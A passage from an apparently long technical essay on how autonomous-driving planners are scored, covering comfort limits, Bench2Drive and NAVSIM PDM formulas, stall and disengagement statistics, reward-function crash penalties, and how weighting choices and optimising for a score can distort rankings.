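Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues used the passengers' labels to set a requirement for software. They classed braking as comfortable up to 0.89 m/s² and highly uncomfortable above 1.89 m/s². They simulated 6,600 encounters with a crossing pedestrian, at car speeds of 30 to 50 km/h, and varied how far ahead the planner could predict the pedestrian's movement. Predicting 1.6 seconds ahead was enough to prevent collisions. Travel time was best at 7 to 8 seconds, and comfort continued to improve up to 15 seconds, which is close to the 15.6 seconds a car at 50 km/h takes to stop when braking at 0.89 m/s². The simulated predictions were perfect, which no real system's are, so a real car might gain less from predicting so far ahead. But the result shows that a developer who tests only for collisions could accept a module that predicts much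 less far ahead than a comfortable ride requires.

Motion sickness is a separate problem, because it builds up over minutes from slow, repeated movements that are individually mild. If a car in stop-and-go traffic speeds up and slows down once every five seconds with a peak acceleration of 1 m/s², its peak jerk is about 1.3 m/s³. It could do this for an hour without exceeding the 3 and 5 limits, yet a passenger who was reading might feel dreadful. Diels, Ye and colleagues object in *Motion Sickness in Automated Vehicles* that the existing measure predicts what percentage of passengers will vomit, while carmakers are more interested in milder sickness. The measure also leaves out whether passengers can see the road and anticipate the next movement, which way they face and how far they recline. These factors are the most likely to change when nobody in the car has to drive.

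### Stalled cars with good comfort scores

Bench2Drive tests end-to-end driving models on 220 simulated routes, each built around a difficult event. Its driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions, and it reports comfort separately. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, October 2026) compared the two measures across twenty published methods. Methods with higher driving scores tended to have lower comfort scores, with a correlation of −0.73. The method with the highest comfort score, 51.5, had one of the lowest driving scores, 30.5.

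The researchers attribute the result mainly to the fact that a stationary car never exceeds any comfort limit. They accept that the need for rough driving in emergencies also contributes. Bench2Drive took its limits from nuPlan, whose developers had fitted them to ordinary human driving, and applied them to routes where the right response is often to brake hard or swerve.

Suppose a car drives roughly for 20 seconds, then gets stuck at a junction for 60. It has 60 comfortable segments out of 80, so it scores 75%. A car that finishes the route in 80 seconds and drives smoothly for half that time scores 50%.

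To examine the problem, the same group ran eight models themselves for a companion paper, *Comfortably Stuck* (2026). Comfort scores had a correlation of 0.97 with the share of time each model spent stationary. Programming errors made this worse. The simulator records 20 frames a second, but the code assumed 10, which doubled the calculated jerk. The code also compared turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, which inflated the rates by a factor of about 57. As a result, almost any segment in which the car moved counted as uncomfortable.

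Correcting the errors reduced the correlation with stationary time only to 0.66, because the stuck car was still collecting a comfortable segment every second. The researchers therefore divided each route by distance instead of time, so that a stationary car earns nothing, and the correlation fell to 0.06. Some models' scores changed a great deal:

| Model | Time stationary | Original comfort | Comfort by distance | Driving score |
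|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 48% | 46.0 | 37.2 | 46.2 |
| SimLingo | 32% | 31.7 | 25.9 | 87.7 |
| Orion | 23% | 14.8 | 76.0 | 75.3 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 7% | 7.8 | 50.3 | 87.2 |

Orion rose from seventh of the eight models to first, and SimLingo fell from third to last. With the new measure, models that drove faster relative to the surrounding traffic tended to be less comfortable. Among models compared at the same speed, the researchers found no sign that better driving was rougher, though eight models are too few to rule out a weak effect. The conflict between comfort and competence in the original scores came mostly from parked cars, and a developer who trusted those scores could have spent months trying to resolve it. The new measure keeps the limits fitted to ordinary driving, so it still penalises a necessary emergency stop.

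### Comparing metrics with human judgement

An earlier study by Jahangirova, Stocco and Tonella, *Quality Metrics and Oracles for Autonomous Vehicles Testing* (2021), tested driving metrics against people's opinions more broadly. They collected 126 metrics from research on human drivers, such as how far a car strays from the centre of its lane and how much its steering angle varies, but could test only 26. Their simulator had one car, which a neural network kept in its lane, and no other traffic, so they had to drop every metric involving another vehicle or a pedestrian.

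In one study, 63 people watched clips of 10 to 15 seconds, some from the original network and some from deliberately damaged copies, and rated them from 1 to 5. Across all three test tracks, 13 of the 26 metrics correlated with the ratings. The average distance from the lane centre had the strongest correlation, at −0.64. Another 12 metrics correlated on at least one track, but some of these correlations are probably due to chance. With three tracks and the usual 5% significance threshold, about four of 26 metrics unrelated to the ratings would still correlate on at least one track.

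The relationship between some metrics and viewers' ratings also reversed between tracks. Viewers preferred faster steering movements on the lakeside track and slower ones on the mountain track, so no single threshold could represent good steering on both. The viewers agreed only moderately with one another, and they judged the driving from video, without feeling the motion.

The metrics were more useful for detecting faults. Jahangirova and colleagues set thresholds on combinations of two to seven metrics and caught between 73% and 100% of the damaged networks, with false alarms in at most 7% of cases. That is a good result for a low-effort automatic check on an empty track, but on real streets, many complaints about automated vehicles come from people outside them.

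### Traffic comfort

Traffic comfort is how smoothly and predictably other road users can move around the vehicle. It can conflict with passenger comfort. A car that waits for a very large gap before turning left gives its passengers a calm ride but holds up the traffic behind it. Hesitation also makes a car hard to predict, as when it creeps forward at a crossing, stops and creeps again while a pedestrian is deciding whether to walk.

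Bench2Drive's efficiency score, the car's speed as a percentage of the speed of nearby traffic, comes closest to measuring this. But if a car crawls along a narrow street at 10 km/h, everyone behind it does 10 km/h too, and a comparison with those vehicles would give 100%. A better measure would compare other people's journeys with what they would have been without the car:

delay to others = Σ (actual travel time − travel time without the car)

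with the sum taken over everyone affected. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues calculate a delay of this kind for the automated car itself by running each simulation with and without the pedestrian. A developer could do the same for the surrounding traffic in a simulator. On a real road nobody observes the journey that would have happened otherwise, so the operator would have to estimate it from traffic data.

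A count of stalls leaves out how much delay each one causes, which can be roughly estimated. Suppose a stalled car completely blocks a lane that carries 600 vehicles an hour. After 10 minutes, 100 vehicles are waiting. If they then leave at 1,800 an hour while others continue to arrive, the queue takes another 5 minutes to clear, and the total delay is 12.5 vehicle-hours. The delay grows with the square of the length of the blockage, so one 50-minute stall would cause as much delay as 25 stalls of 10 minutes, unless drivers found another route. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a woman who spent 50 minutes behind two Waymo cars at a junction before she called the police. This is one anecdote, but in a count of stalls it would register much the same as a two-minute stall.

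Obstructing an emergency vehicle is more serious, and measures of the car's own driving are unlikely to show it. If a driverless car delays a fire engine by four minutes, the person harmed may be in a burning building several streets away, and nobody will record a crash involving the car. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarises a CNN investigation that found disruptions to emergency response and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists, alongside Waymo's good record on serious injuries. To calculate a rate for such disruptions, a city would need to log how often fire and ambulance crews met these cars and how long each encounter delayed them.

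Traffic comfort can also conflict with the law. Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses, partly because of features meant to keep the cars out of the buses' way. On a measure of delay alone, those passes would have scored better than stopping.

### Completed trips and easier roads

Functionality measures are meant to identify cars that are safe and comfortable because they stay still. Route completion is the share of a planned route that the car drives, and progress compares the distance it drives with the distance it could reasonably have driven. Bench2Drive's success rate is the share of routes completed in time without a traffic violation. Distelzweig and colleagues require the car to come within 2 metres of its goal. They need this condition because, under their rules, a stationary car is never at fault when another vehicle hits it.

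Improving safety can reduce progress and comfort. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues gave an existing driving model a new component that estimates whether each possible speed would bring the car too close to others. In the harder stage of a test based on real driving data, the model's score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 79.9 to 90.3, but its progress score fell from 89.6 to 78.8 and one of its comfort scores fell from 66.7 to 51.6. Whether this was an improvement depends on the weight given to each measure, and a developer who published only the collision score would omit the declines in progress and comfort.

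Scores also depend heavily on the choice of test scenarios. Distelzweig and colleagues drew one set of 1,000 scenarios at random from recorded traffic and another from the most interactive situations, such as merges and blocked lanes. They compared a rule-based planner, which cannot change lanes, with one trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards. Against the same simulated traffic, the rule-based planner scored higher on the random set (63.7 to 58.8) but lower on the interactive set (24.0 to 46.7). Its developer could truthfully report the better result by choosing the random set.

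A taxi operator can achieve something similar by refusing difficult trips. Suppose customers request 1,000 trips, of which 100 cross a difficult district. The cars fail to complete 20 of those 100 and 9 of the other 900, so they complete 97.1% of accepted trips. If the operator stops serving the district, the figure rises to 99%, but only 891 of the 1,000 requested trips are completed, down from 971. The completion rate rises whether or not the operator has a good reason to withdraw from the district.

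A driving model can also complete a trip with help that its score doesn't show. *Comfortably Stuck* describes how Bench2Drive's default controller often replaced a model's steering with its own, aimed at the next point on the route. When the researchers turned this off on a set of ten routes, the driving score of UniAD, a well-known model, fell from 53.4 to 19.8 and its success rate fell from 30% to zero. Another model, VAD, was almost unaffected. The researchers also tested a program that ignores all sensor data and drives at 18 km/h towards the next route point. With the default controller, it scored 48.6, about five points below UniAD. It is just as important to know how much of the driving the software did on real roads.

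### Disengagements and their replacements

The oldest measure of how much human help an automated car needs is the disengagement, which occurs when a test car's automated mode switches off because the software detects a failure or the test driver takes over for safety. California's Department of Motor Vehicles has long collected yearly counts from companies that test there, and people often rank the companies by miles driven per disengagement. Jahangirova and colleagues consider the frequency of human intervention misleading because it doesn't show in detail how well the car drives.

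A company can also easily raise its mileage per disengagement without changing the software because, like a crash rate, the figure depends on where the car drives. If a car needs a takeover every 1,000 miles in the city and every 20,000 miles on motorways, raising the motorway share of its mileage from 50% to 90% increases its average from about 1,900 miles per takeover to about 6,900. The company could also stop counting precautionary takeovers. If those were six in ten of the total, its reported mileage per disengagement would be 2.5 times as high. Worse, a test driver who knows that the company wants a low count may wait a little longer before taking over.

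A driverless car has no test driver to take over, so the disengagement count loses most of its meaning just as the company begins to serve the public. In 2025, the California department proposed replacing disengagement reports with reports on system failures, hard braking and immobilised vehicles. These suit driverless fleets better because they describe events that still happen without a test driver, but each needs a careful definition. Suppose 40 cars stop unexpectedly in a month. Thirty move off within two minutes, eight take up to 15 minutes, and two need a tow truck. The operator could report 40, 10 or 2 immobilisations, depending on the definition. A regulator who also collected the time and place of each stop could estimate the delay to others and would have less reason to argue over the cut-off.

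Remote assistance helps to keep these numbers down. An assistant usually answers a question about the scene, as in the school-bus incident of January 2026, rather than steering the car. An operator could publish the number of such requests per thousand miles, but a lower number is not necessarily better, because engineers can reduce it by letting the car guess more often, even if it then makes more mistakes. To judge remote assistance, outsiders would also need to know how quickly assistants answered and how often they were wrong.

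An average also hides sudden peaks. If each car in a fleet of 3,000 needs an assistant for 30 seconds once an hour, the fleet keeps 25 assistants busy on average. If an unusual event makes 600 of the cars need the same help every two minutes, the fleet needs 170 assistants. If the operator has 40 on duty, most of those 600 cars will wait, perhaps in the middle of a junction.

### When many cars stop at once

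Something like this happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of the city and Waymo cars stopped at junctions. Waymo said its cars could treat a dead light as a four-way stop but sometimes asked an assistant for confirmation. The outage produced a surge of requests, and some answers came late. This caution worked well when one light failed, but it helped to block streets when hundreds failed together.

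On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic near the Presidio, a large park in San Francisco, after a firework display at the Golden Gate Bridge. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that cars ran out of charge while idling in the jam and held up traffic for hours. Tow trucks had to remove some of them. Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, reports that one car drove over a lit firework and caught fire. The Machine Record's incident register entry, *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*, lists no injuries.

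That evening would barely change the usual safety figures. Waymo's fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week, and at its average rate it would have about three injury crashes in that distance. If 40 cars stalled, even the rate of immobilisations would look modest, at about one per 100,000 miles for the week. Forty stalls in different cities would give the same rate, but most drivers could have got round a single car. The cars near the Presidio failed together because they had the same software and the same kind of battery, and were caught in the same traffic jam.

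The stalls continued as the service grew. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported in August that the cars kept meeting situations they weren't prepared to handle as Waymo expanded to 15 US cities. The increase in glitches doesn't prove that the software was getting worse, because the fleet was also driving more. But more failures mean more disruption for people who live on the affected streets, even if the rate per mile hasn't risen.

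In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Waymo had issued a recall over flooded roads earlier in the year. Stopping at the edge of deep water is much safer than driving into it, so some of the jams may have resulted from more cautious behaviour. Pausing the service also makes the figures look better, because cars that are off the road have no crashes, stalls, uncomfortable passengers or uncompleted trips. An operator can correct for this by also publishing the hours of service it promised and the share it delivered. To prevent a repeat of the July jam, a city could limit how many cars from one fleet may stand in the same few streets at once. An annual average could not replace this limit, because the limit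 would apply at every moment.

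## Combining the measures into one score

A paused fleet is an extreme case of a conflict that comes up when developers compare two versions of driving software. A parked car is safe and comfortable but not useful, and making it more useful usually reduces its safety or comfort. If a new release beats the old one on every measure, nobody has to weigh the measures against each other. More often it is better on some and worse on others, and somebody has to decide how much risk to accept for a given amount of progress.

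*Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that trades a little safety for progress step by step. It generates 128 possible paths and revises its choice over ten rounds, allowing for how other drivers might respond. On a random set of recorded traffic scenarios, the very cautious paths it picked before the first round scored 47 out of 100 for progress and 99.3 for avoiding collisions. After ten rounds, progress had risen to 87, while the collision score had slipped to 98.9 and the score for keeping a safe time to collision had fallen from 97.5 to 95. The overall score rose from 61.9 to 90.9, helped by a smoother ride. That result depends on a decision, made before the test, that 40 points of progress outweigh the small losses in safety, though few people would object to it.

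### Sums, gates and thresholds

The simplest way to combine measures is a weighted sum. If s₁ to sₙ are the scores on the separate measures, the total is

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

where the weights w act as exchange rates. A weighted sum gives credit for partial success, but it also lets a car make up for a collision with enough progress, unless the weight on collisions is very large.

A gate is a term that multiplies the rest of the score, so failing it cuts the total sharply or brings it to zero. Bench2Drive's driving score treats infractions this way, multiplying the share of the route completed by 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*).

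Developers can also set a separate threshold for each measure and calculate no total at all.

These methods can rank the same drives differently. In the table below, the weighted sum is a plain average of five scores: no collision, staying on the road, a safe time to collision, progress and comfort. The PDM score, from the NAVSIM benchmark, uses the first two as gates and averages the other three.

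| Drive | Plain average | PDM score | Bench2Drive driving score | Threshold on each measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked throughout | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0 | Fails on progress |
| Completed smoothly | 1 | 1 | 1 | Passes |
| Completed roughly | 0.80 | 0.83 | 1 | Fails on comfort |
| Smooth until it hits a vehicle halfway, then stops | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 | Fails on safety |

Under the plain average, a rough but complete trip scores no higher than staying parked. Bench2Drive's driving score ranks the parked car last, below the car that crashes. The PDM score ranks the crash last but still gives the parked car more than half the maximum score.

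Multiplying penalties can also produce rankings that probably nobody intended. A car that finishes a Bench2Drive route after running two red lights scores 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which is lower than the 0.50 for a car that finishes after hitting a pedestrian.

Thresholds avoid such trade-offs. A developer might require at most one at-fault collision in 1,000 scenes, comfortable driving in 95% of them and average progress of at least 0.8. More comfort can't make up for a second collision. But a release with no collisions and progress of 0.79 fails, while one that barely meets all three limits passes. Thresholds also can't rank the releases that pass, which a research competition needs to do. One compromise is to set thresholds for safety and rank the releases that pass by progress. Another is to rank the rules by priority.

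### The PDM score term by term

Dauner and colleagues (2024), in *NAVSIM*, introduced a benchmark that tests planners on about 12,000 difficult moments from recorded traffic. The planner sees the sensor data once and commits to a path for the next four seconds. A simulator then moves the car along that path while everyone else repeats their recorded movements. The score for each scene is

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C) / 12

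NC stands for "no at-fault collision". It is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits a static object such as a traffic cone, and 0 if it hits a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian. Collisions while the car is standing still and certain collisions from behind do not count against it. DAC, "drivable area compliance", is 1 if the whole car stays on the road surface and 0 if any part leaves it.

The three terms in brackets form a weighted average. TTC is 1 if the time to collision never falls below a set limit, and 0 otherwise. EP, "ego progress", is the distance the car covers along its route divided by the distance it could safely cover, as calculated by a rule-based planner with perfect information about the scene. C is 1 if acceleration, jerk and turning all stay within comfort limits, and 0 otherwise.

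A car that passes both gates, keeps a safe time to collision, drives comfortably and makes 80% of the possible progress scores (5 + 4 + 2)/12 = 0.917. If the ride is uncomfortable, the score falls to 9/12 = 0.75. Failing the comfort test lowers the score as much as losing 40% of the possible progress, since 5 × 0.4 = 2. If the ride is comfortable but the car clips a cone, the score halves from 0.917 to 0.458, assuming the other terms do not change.

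A parked car in the same scene scores 7/12, or 0.583, because it gets full marks for everything except progress. A car that covers the full distance comfortably but comes dangerously close to another vehicle gets the same score, although most passengers and insurers would disagree that the two are equally good. According to *Latent-WAM* (2026), another benchmark, HUGSIM, leaves progress out of the average and multiplies the whole score by the share of the route completed, so a car that never moves scores zero.

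The original PDM score also had no term for traffic lights, so running a red light did not lower the score unless it led to something the score did penalize. NAVSIM's second version added gates for red lights and for driving in the wrong direction, as well as terms for lane keeping and a second kind of comfort. *Vault* (2026) gives the new formula, in which the weights add up to 16 and progress accounts for 31% of the average instead of 42%. The new version also waives the penalty for most violations if the human driver in the recording committed the same one. This is sensible when the human crossed a line to get round a parked lorry, but a planner that crosses the line for no good reason also avoids the penalty. The original formula remains in use, and *ReactDrive* (2026), published in November, reports it with the default weights.

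### Two collisions in a hundred scenes

The gates work within a scene, but the published result is an average over all of them. Suppose one planner scores 0.95 in 98 scenes and causes a collision in the other two, and a second planner scores 0.92 in all 100. The averages are

(98 × 0.95 + 2 × 0) / 100 = 0.931 and 0.92

so the planner that crashes ranks higher. It would still be ahead with three collisions. In general, a planner that scores a when it doesn't crash beats a crash-free planner that scores b as long as it crashes in less than 1 − b/a of the scenes. The gate makes a collision worth zero, but zero is only about one point worse than average when it is one scene in a hundred.

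Something similar happens with real planners. Wang and colleagues list the component scores of eight, including these two:

| Planner | No at-fault collision | Drivable area | Time to collision | Progress | PDM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 98.6 | 98.6 | 95.5 | 91.3 | 93.5 |
| SafeDrive | 99.5 | 99.0 | 97.2 | 84.3 | 91.6 |

DriveSuprim loses almost three times as many points for collisions as SafeDrive, but it ranks higher because it makes more progress. Its collision score of 98.6 means it caused a collision in at least 1.4% of the scenes, or about 170 of the 12,000. This is not a crash rate for the road, because the scenes are unusually hard and a real planner could change its path during the four seconds.

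The human drivers in the recordings scored 94.8, with 100 for collisions and 87.5 for progress. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report 93.8 for their planner in *PlanWAM*. DriveSuprim shows that a planner can get close to the human total while crashing more often than the humans did, if it also drives further, so a similar total doesn't necessarily mean near-human driving. The humans' perfect collision score is partly due to the test's design, because Dauner and colleagues removed every scene in which the human path scored below 0.8.

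A reader also cannot calculate the total from the averages of its components. For TransFuser, one of the planners in the NAVSIM study, putting the averages into the formula gives 80.1, but the actual score was 84.0. The actual score is higher because failures tend to occur in the same scenes, and a scene that already scores zero cannot score lower. To find out how many collisions a planner caused, a reader needs the collision score rather than the total.

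A stricter benchmark could apply the gate to the whole test, so that a single at-fault collision would make the final score zero. All eight planners that Wang and colleagues list would then score zero, so the benchmark could not rank them.

### How many crashes a score will accept

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, devised a way to find out how much risk a score allows. They applied it to reward functions, which assign the points that software tries to maximise in reinforcement learning. The test compares three trips: one that succeeds, one that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and one that never starts because the car stays parked. Almost everyone would put them in that order with the crash moved to the end, so a sound score should give

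G(crash) < G(parked) < G(success)

where G is the total number of points for a trip.

If the order is right, the next thing to find is how much risk of a crash would make driving no better than staying parked. Let p be the probability that a trip succeeds and 1 − p the probability that it ends in a crash. Driving and parking have the same expected score when

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

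which gives

p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

Knox and colleagues call this the indifference point. At that point there are p/(1 − p) successful trips for every crash, and the crash adds another half trip. If a full trip has length L, the distance driven per crash is

(p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × L

In the paper's example, a crash scores −10, staying parked −5 and success 10, so driving and staying parked have the same average score when the probability of success is p = 5/20 = 0.25. With 1 km trips, this corresponds to 0.83 km per crash. A car that drives further than that between crashes would score better on average than a parked one.

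Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of them closely. For nine of the ten, published between 2017 and 2020, they could compare the score for a trip that ended in a crash with the score for staying parked. Seven gave the crash more points. One of the seven scoring systems came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It awarded a point for every metre of progress, so on a 1 km route a crash halfway earned 501 points and staying parked earned none. They report that the penalty for total damage to the car was 0.00002 points, the value of driving a fiftieth of a millimetre.

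The other two reward functions ranked the outcomes correctly but were very lenient about crashes. One, for crossing junctions, gave −10.1 for a crash, −1 for waiting until time ran out and 0.8 for success, which works out at an acceptable rate of one crash every 0.11 km. For the stricter one, the rate was one every 1.02 km. For comparison, the researchers estimated the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying that age group's normal rate by 37. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions would have favoured driving with about 2,000 times as many crashes as those drivers have.

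These results describe early research and don't show that any car on the road was trained this way. One of the nine papers used a racing game, where crashing matters less. Knox and colleagues also had to assume route lengths and speeds when the papers didn't give them. They weighted all points equally, although training in nearly all the papers counted later points less than earlier ones. But the 2,000-fold gap is too large for such assumptions to explain.

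Low crash penalties also had a practical purpose. Software that has just begun to learn crashes constantly, and if every crash carries a very large penalty, it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. The low penalty then helps the software learn, and the final score still weighs crashes correctly against the other measures.

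### The same test on newer scores

The PDM score ranks the three trips correctly, with 0 for a crash, 0.583 for staying parked and 0.917 for the good drive described above. Its indifference point is 0.583/0.917 = 0.636, the share of scenes a planner must complete successfully to match a parked car if it crashes in the rest. That is 1.75 successful scenes for every crash. Adding the half scene that ends in the crash gives 2.25 scenes of four seconds each. A planner therefore scores better than a parked car if it goes more than nine seconds between crashes, or 75 metres at 30 km/h.

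Bench2Drive's driving score can wrongly rank a crash above standing still. A car that hits another vehicle halfway along the route and stops there scores 0.30 (0.5 for route completion × 0.6 for the collision), while a car that stays parked scores zero. Multiplying by route completion removes the reward for standing still, but it also makes standing still the worst possible result. HUGSIM's score has the same problem, because a car earns some credit for any progress before a crash.

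These benchmarks are defensible as long as people use the scores only to rank planners, all of which move and most of which rarely crash, and not to decide whether a car should drive at all. That defence is weaker once developers train software to maximise the scores.

It is easy to calculate what a realistic penalty would be. If staying parked is worth 0 and a successful trip 1, the indifference equation becomes

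G(crash) = −p / (1 − p)

Suppose the acceptable rate is one injury crash in 100,000 trips, or one per million miles if each trip is ten miles. The penalty for a crash must then be 99,999 points, about the total for 100,000 good trips. In a test of 12,000 scenes, a single crash would outweigh everything else, and the ranking would depend almost entirely on a few rare events. A realistic penalty requires far more driving than a benchmark can offer, which is a good reason to keep a separate limit on crashes and use the combined score for everything else.

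### Who chooses the weights

The PDM score's weights of 5, 5 and 2 came from an existing planner and from the rules of a 2023 research competition. Knox and colleagues asked the researchers behind the ten papers they reviewed how they had designed their reward functions. All eight who described the process had adjusted the weights or the terms by trial and error until the software drove acceptably. The resulting weights reflect what suited one learning method in one simulator, and nobody had asked passengers or pedestrians what they would accept.

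The choice of weights matters because it can benefit some people and harm others. A higher weight on progress helps passengers and the taxi company, but not a cyclist whom the car passes more closely. The PDM score leaves out the delay to people queuing behind a hesitant car, which has the same effect as giving that delay a weight of zero. Knox and colleagues add that the right weights may differ between regions with different driving cultures, and even between trips in the same car. For example, a passenger going to a pharmacy may need urgent medicine or may want a snack. Knox and colleagues also found no established method for measuring how well a score matches the interests of everyone it affects.

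Even defining a single term can involve a choice of this kind. Suppose one taxi service always drops its passengers halfway to their destination, and another cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Both average 50% progress, but Knox and colleagues say they would much rather use the service that cancels, and most commuters would probably agree.

One proposal is to express every measure in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, and government agencies use this figure to decide how much to spend on reducing small risks of death. At the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the risk of death costs about 13 cents a mile, or $1.26 for a ten-mile trip. Halving that risk is worth 63 cents. If a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, a car that halves the risk but arrives three minutes later is worse by this calculation,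 because the delay costs $1.

Many people will dislike that conclusion, and it leaves out injuries, which would strengthen the case for the safer car. But any weighted score involves trades like this, and prices at least let outsiders see and dispute them. The harder objection is that the passenger saves the three minutes while people outside the car bear part of the risk. Adding up everyone's dollars treats this as if the passenger had accepted all of the risk.

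Developers can also postpone deciding how to weight the measures. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, software learns a range of policies that balance the measures differently, and the operator can compare them later and pick one. This would be convenient if, for example, the price of electricity changed.

### Whether rankings survive other weights

If planner A is at least as good as planner B on every measure in every scene, no set of positive weights can put B ahead. The choice of weights can change the ranking only when each planner is better than the other at something. Suppose two planners both pass the gates and keep a safe time to collision. The first makes 90% of the possible progress with an uncomfortable ride, and the second makes 60% comfortably. With the PDM weights, the first scores 0.792 and the second 0.833. Reducing the weight on comfort from 2 to 1 reverses the order,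 with scores of 0.864 and 0.818. The two planners tie at a comfort weight of 1.5.

Dauner and colleagues report that the top three entries in their 2024 competition kept their places when all three averaged terms had equal weight. This is reassuring, but the test was not demanding. Equal weights mainly double comfort's share of the average, from 17% to 33%, and nearly all the planners they tested had a comfort score of 100. Comfort therefore adds the same amount to nearly every planner's average, whatever its weight.

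Wang and colleagues found the same saturation in their eight planners, whose comfort scores were all at least 99.9. The planners' PDM scores had a rank correlation of 0.90 with their Bench2Drive driving scores. A simpler product, NC × DAC × EP, which leaves out comfort and time to collision, correlated equally well. Progress alone had a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.45 for the collision score. This does not show that progress matters more than avoiding collisions, because the planners' collision scores were within two points of one another and Bench2Drive's score depends heavily on how much of the route a car completes.

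Changing how the measures are combined can matter more than changing their weights. SafeDrive, which had the best safety scores of the eight planners, ranked third on the PDM score but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation is doubtful, because the version of Bench2Drive they used reports slow driving separately, and two of the planners that overtook SafeDrive in the ranking had made less progress than it did in NAVSIM. Still, the way slow driving is treated does affect total scores. Another planner, Hydra-NeXt, scored 65.9 under rules that multiply the score by a penalty for slow driving, and 73.9 under rules that omit the penalty and allow more time.

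*nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of rare and difficult situations, provides the most explicit test of weights. Its score also has gates for collisions and leaving the road, but the average gives 30% to progress, 20% to comfort and 50% to "human-likeness", which depends on how close the car is after five seconds to where the human driver ended up. A car within 1 metre gets full marks, and one 8 metres or more away gets none.

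These terms overlap, so the stated weights are misleading. If the human covers 40 metres and the car follows the same path but stops 10 metres short, it loses a quarter of its progress score and all of its human-likeness score. If the car passes both gates and the ride is comfortable, its total is 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.2 = 0.425, even though stopping short may have been safe. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that one recorded drive cannot represent every safe alternative, and they describe their weights as reasonable but not uniquely correct.

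They scored six versions of their own driving model with five sets of weights, training each version three times. These are the averages for three of the versions under three of the weightings:

| Weights (progress / comfort / human-likeness) | No reasoning data | Decision data | All reasoning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 / 20 / 50 (default) | 64.5 | 71.5 | 72.9 |
| 25 / 50 / 25 | 74.4 | 80.5 | 81.8 |
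| 20 / 20 / 60 | 61.9 | 69.1 | 70.4 |

The version trained on all the reasoning data, which explains scenes, decisions and alternatives, came first under all five weightings, and the version trained on none of it came last. Two versions in the middle swapped places when progress had the largest weight, but the difference between them was then 0.02 points, far less than the variation between training runs.

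The main finding, that reasoning data helps, does not depend on the weights. This was a fairly easy test, however, because the six versions share a design and the best is strong on nearly every component. Planners from different laboratories that balance caution and speed differently would be a harder test. The totals are much less stable than the order. The winning version scores from 70.4 to 81.8 depending on the weights, a wider range than the 8.3-point gap between it and the version without reasoning data under the default weights. If researchers published the component scores for every scene, a city or an insurer could apply its own weights and see whether the same planner still came first.

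## What happens when software is optimised for the score

A score that ranks today's planners well can still be a bad training target. Planners that rarely leave the road also tend to stay in lane and brake smoothly, so a score that checks only some of these habits still puts most planners in the right order. Training on the score can break that connection because it rewards any change that raises the score, including one that makes the driving worse in a way the score doesn't measure.

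This is a case of Goodhart's law. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Goodhart noticed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. Strathern later gave the law its familiar form, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Let S be the score, D a measure of the driving it is supposed to reflect, and Δ the change that training produces. S and D may rise and fall together across a hundred existing planners, and a developer who trains on S may still end up with

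ΔS > 0 and ΔD < 0

Developers now optimise driving software for NAVSIM's PDM score, which has gates for collisions and leaving the road. Some use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning. Others have the planner propose many paths and pick the one with the highest predicted score.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the planner produces a plan from a recorded scene, and the scorer evaluates the plan against the recording. The plan does not affect the planner's next input. In a closed-loop test, the simulator moves the car along the start of the plan, and the planner then plans again using the view from the new position, so its errors can accumulate. NAVSIM is open-loop and Bench2Drive is closed-loop. *DriveE2E* (2025) describes a mixture in which the planner receives the view from wherever it has driven, but other road users repeat their recorded movements,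 so they do not brake for the car.

Open-loop tests are easy to run and repeat, but their traditional measure, the distance between the plan and the human driver's path, poorly predicts closed-loop results. Across seven planners, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.36 between this distance and the closed-loop driving score, which is too weak to distinguish from chance. The PDM score had a correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop score.

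Open-loop and closed-loop tests can still give conflicting results, and the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives several reasons. An open-loop test puts the planner only in positions that a human driver reached. It often penalises a sensible path that the human did not take, and it usually leaves out other drivers' reactions. Closed-loop results also depend on the controller and the simulator.

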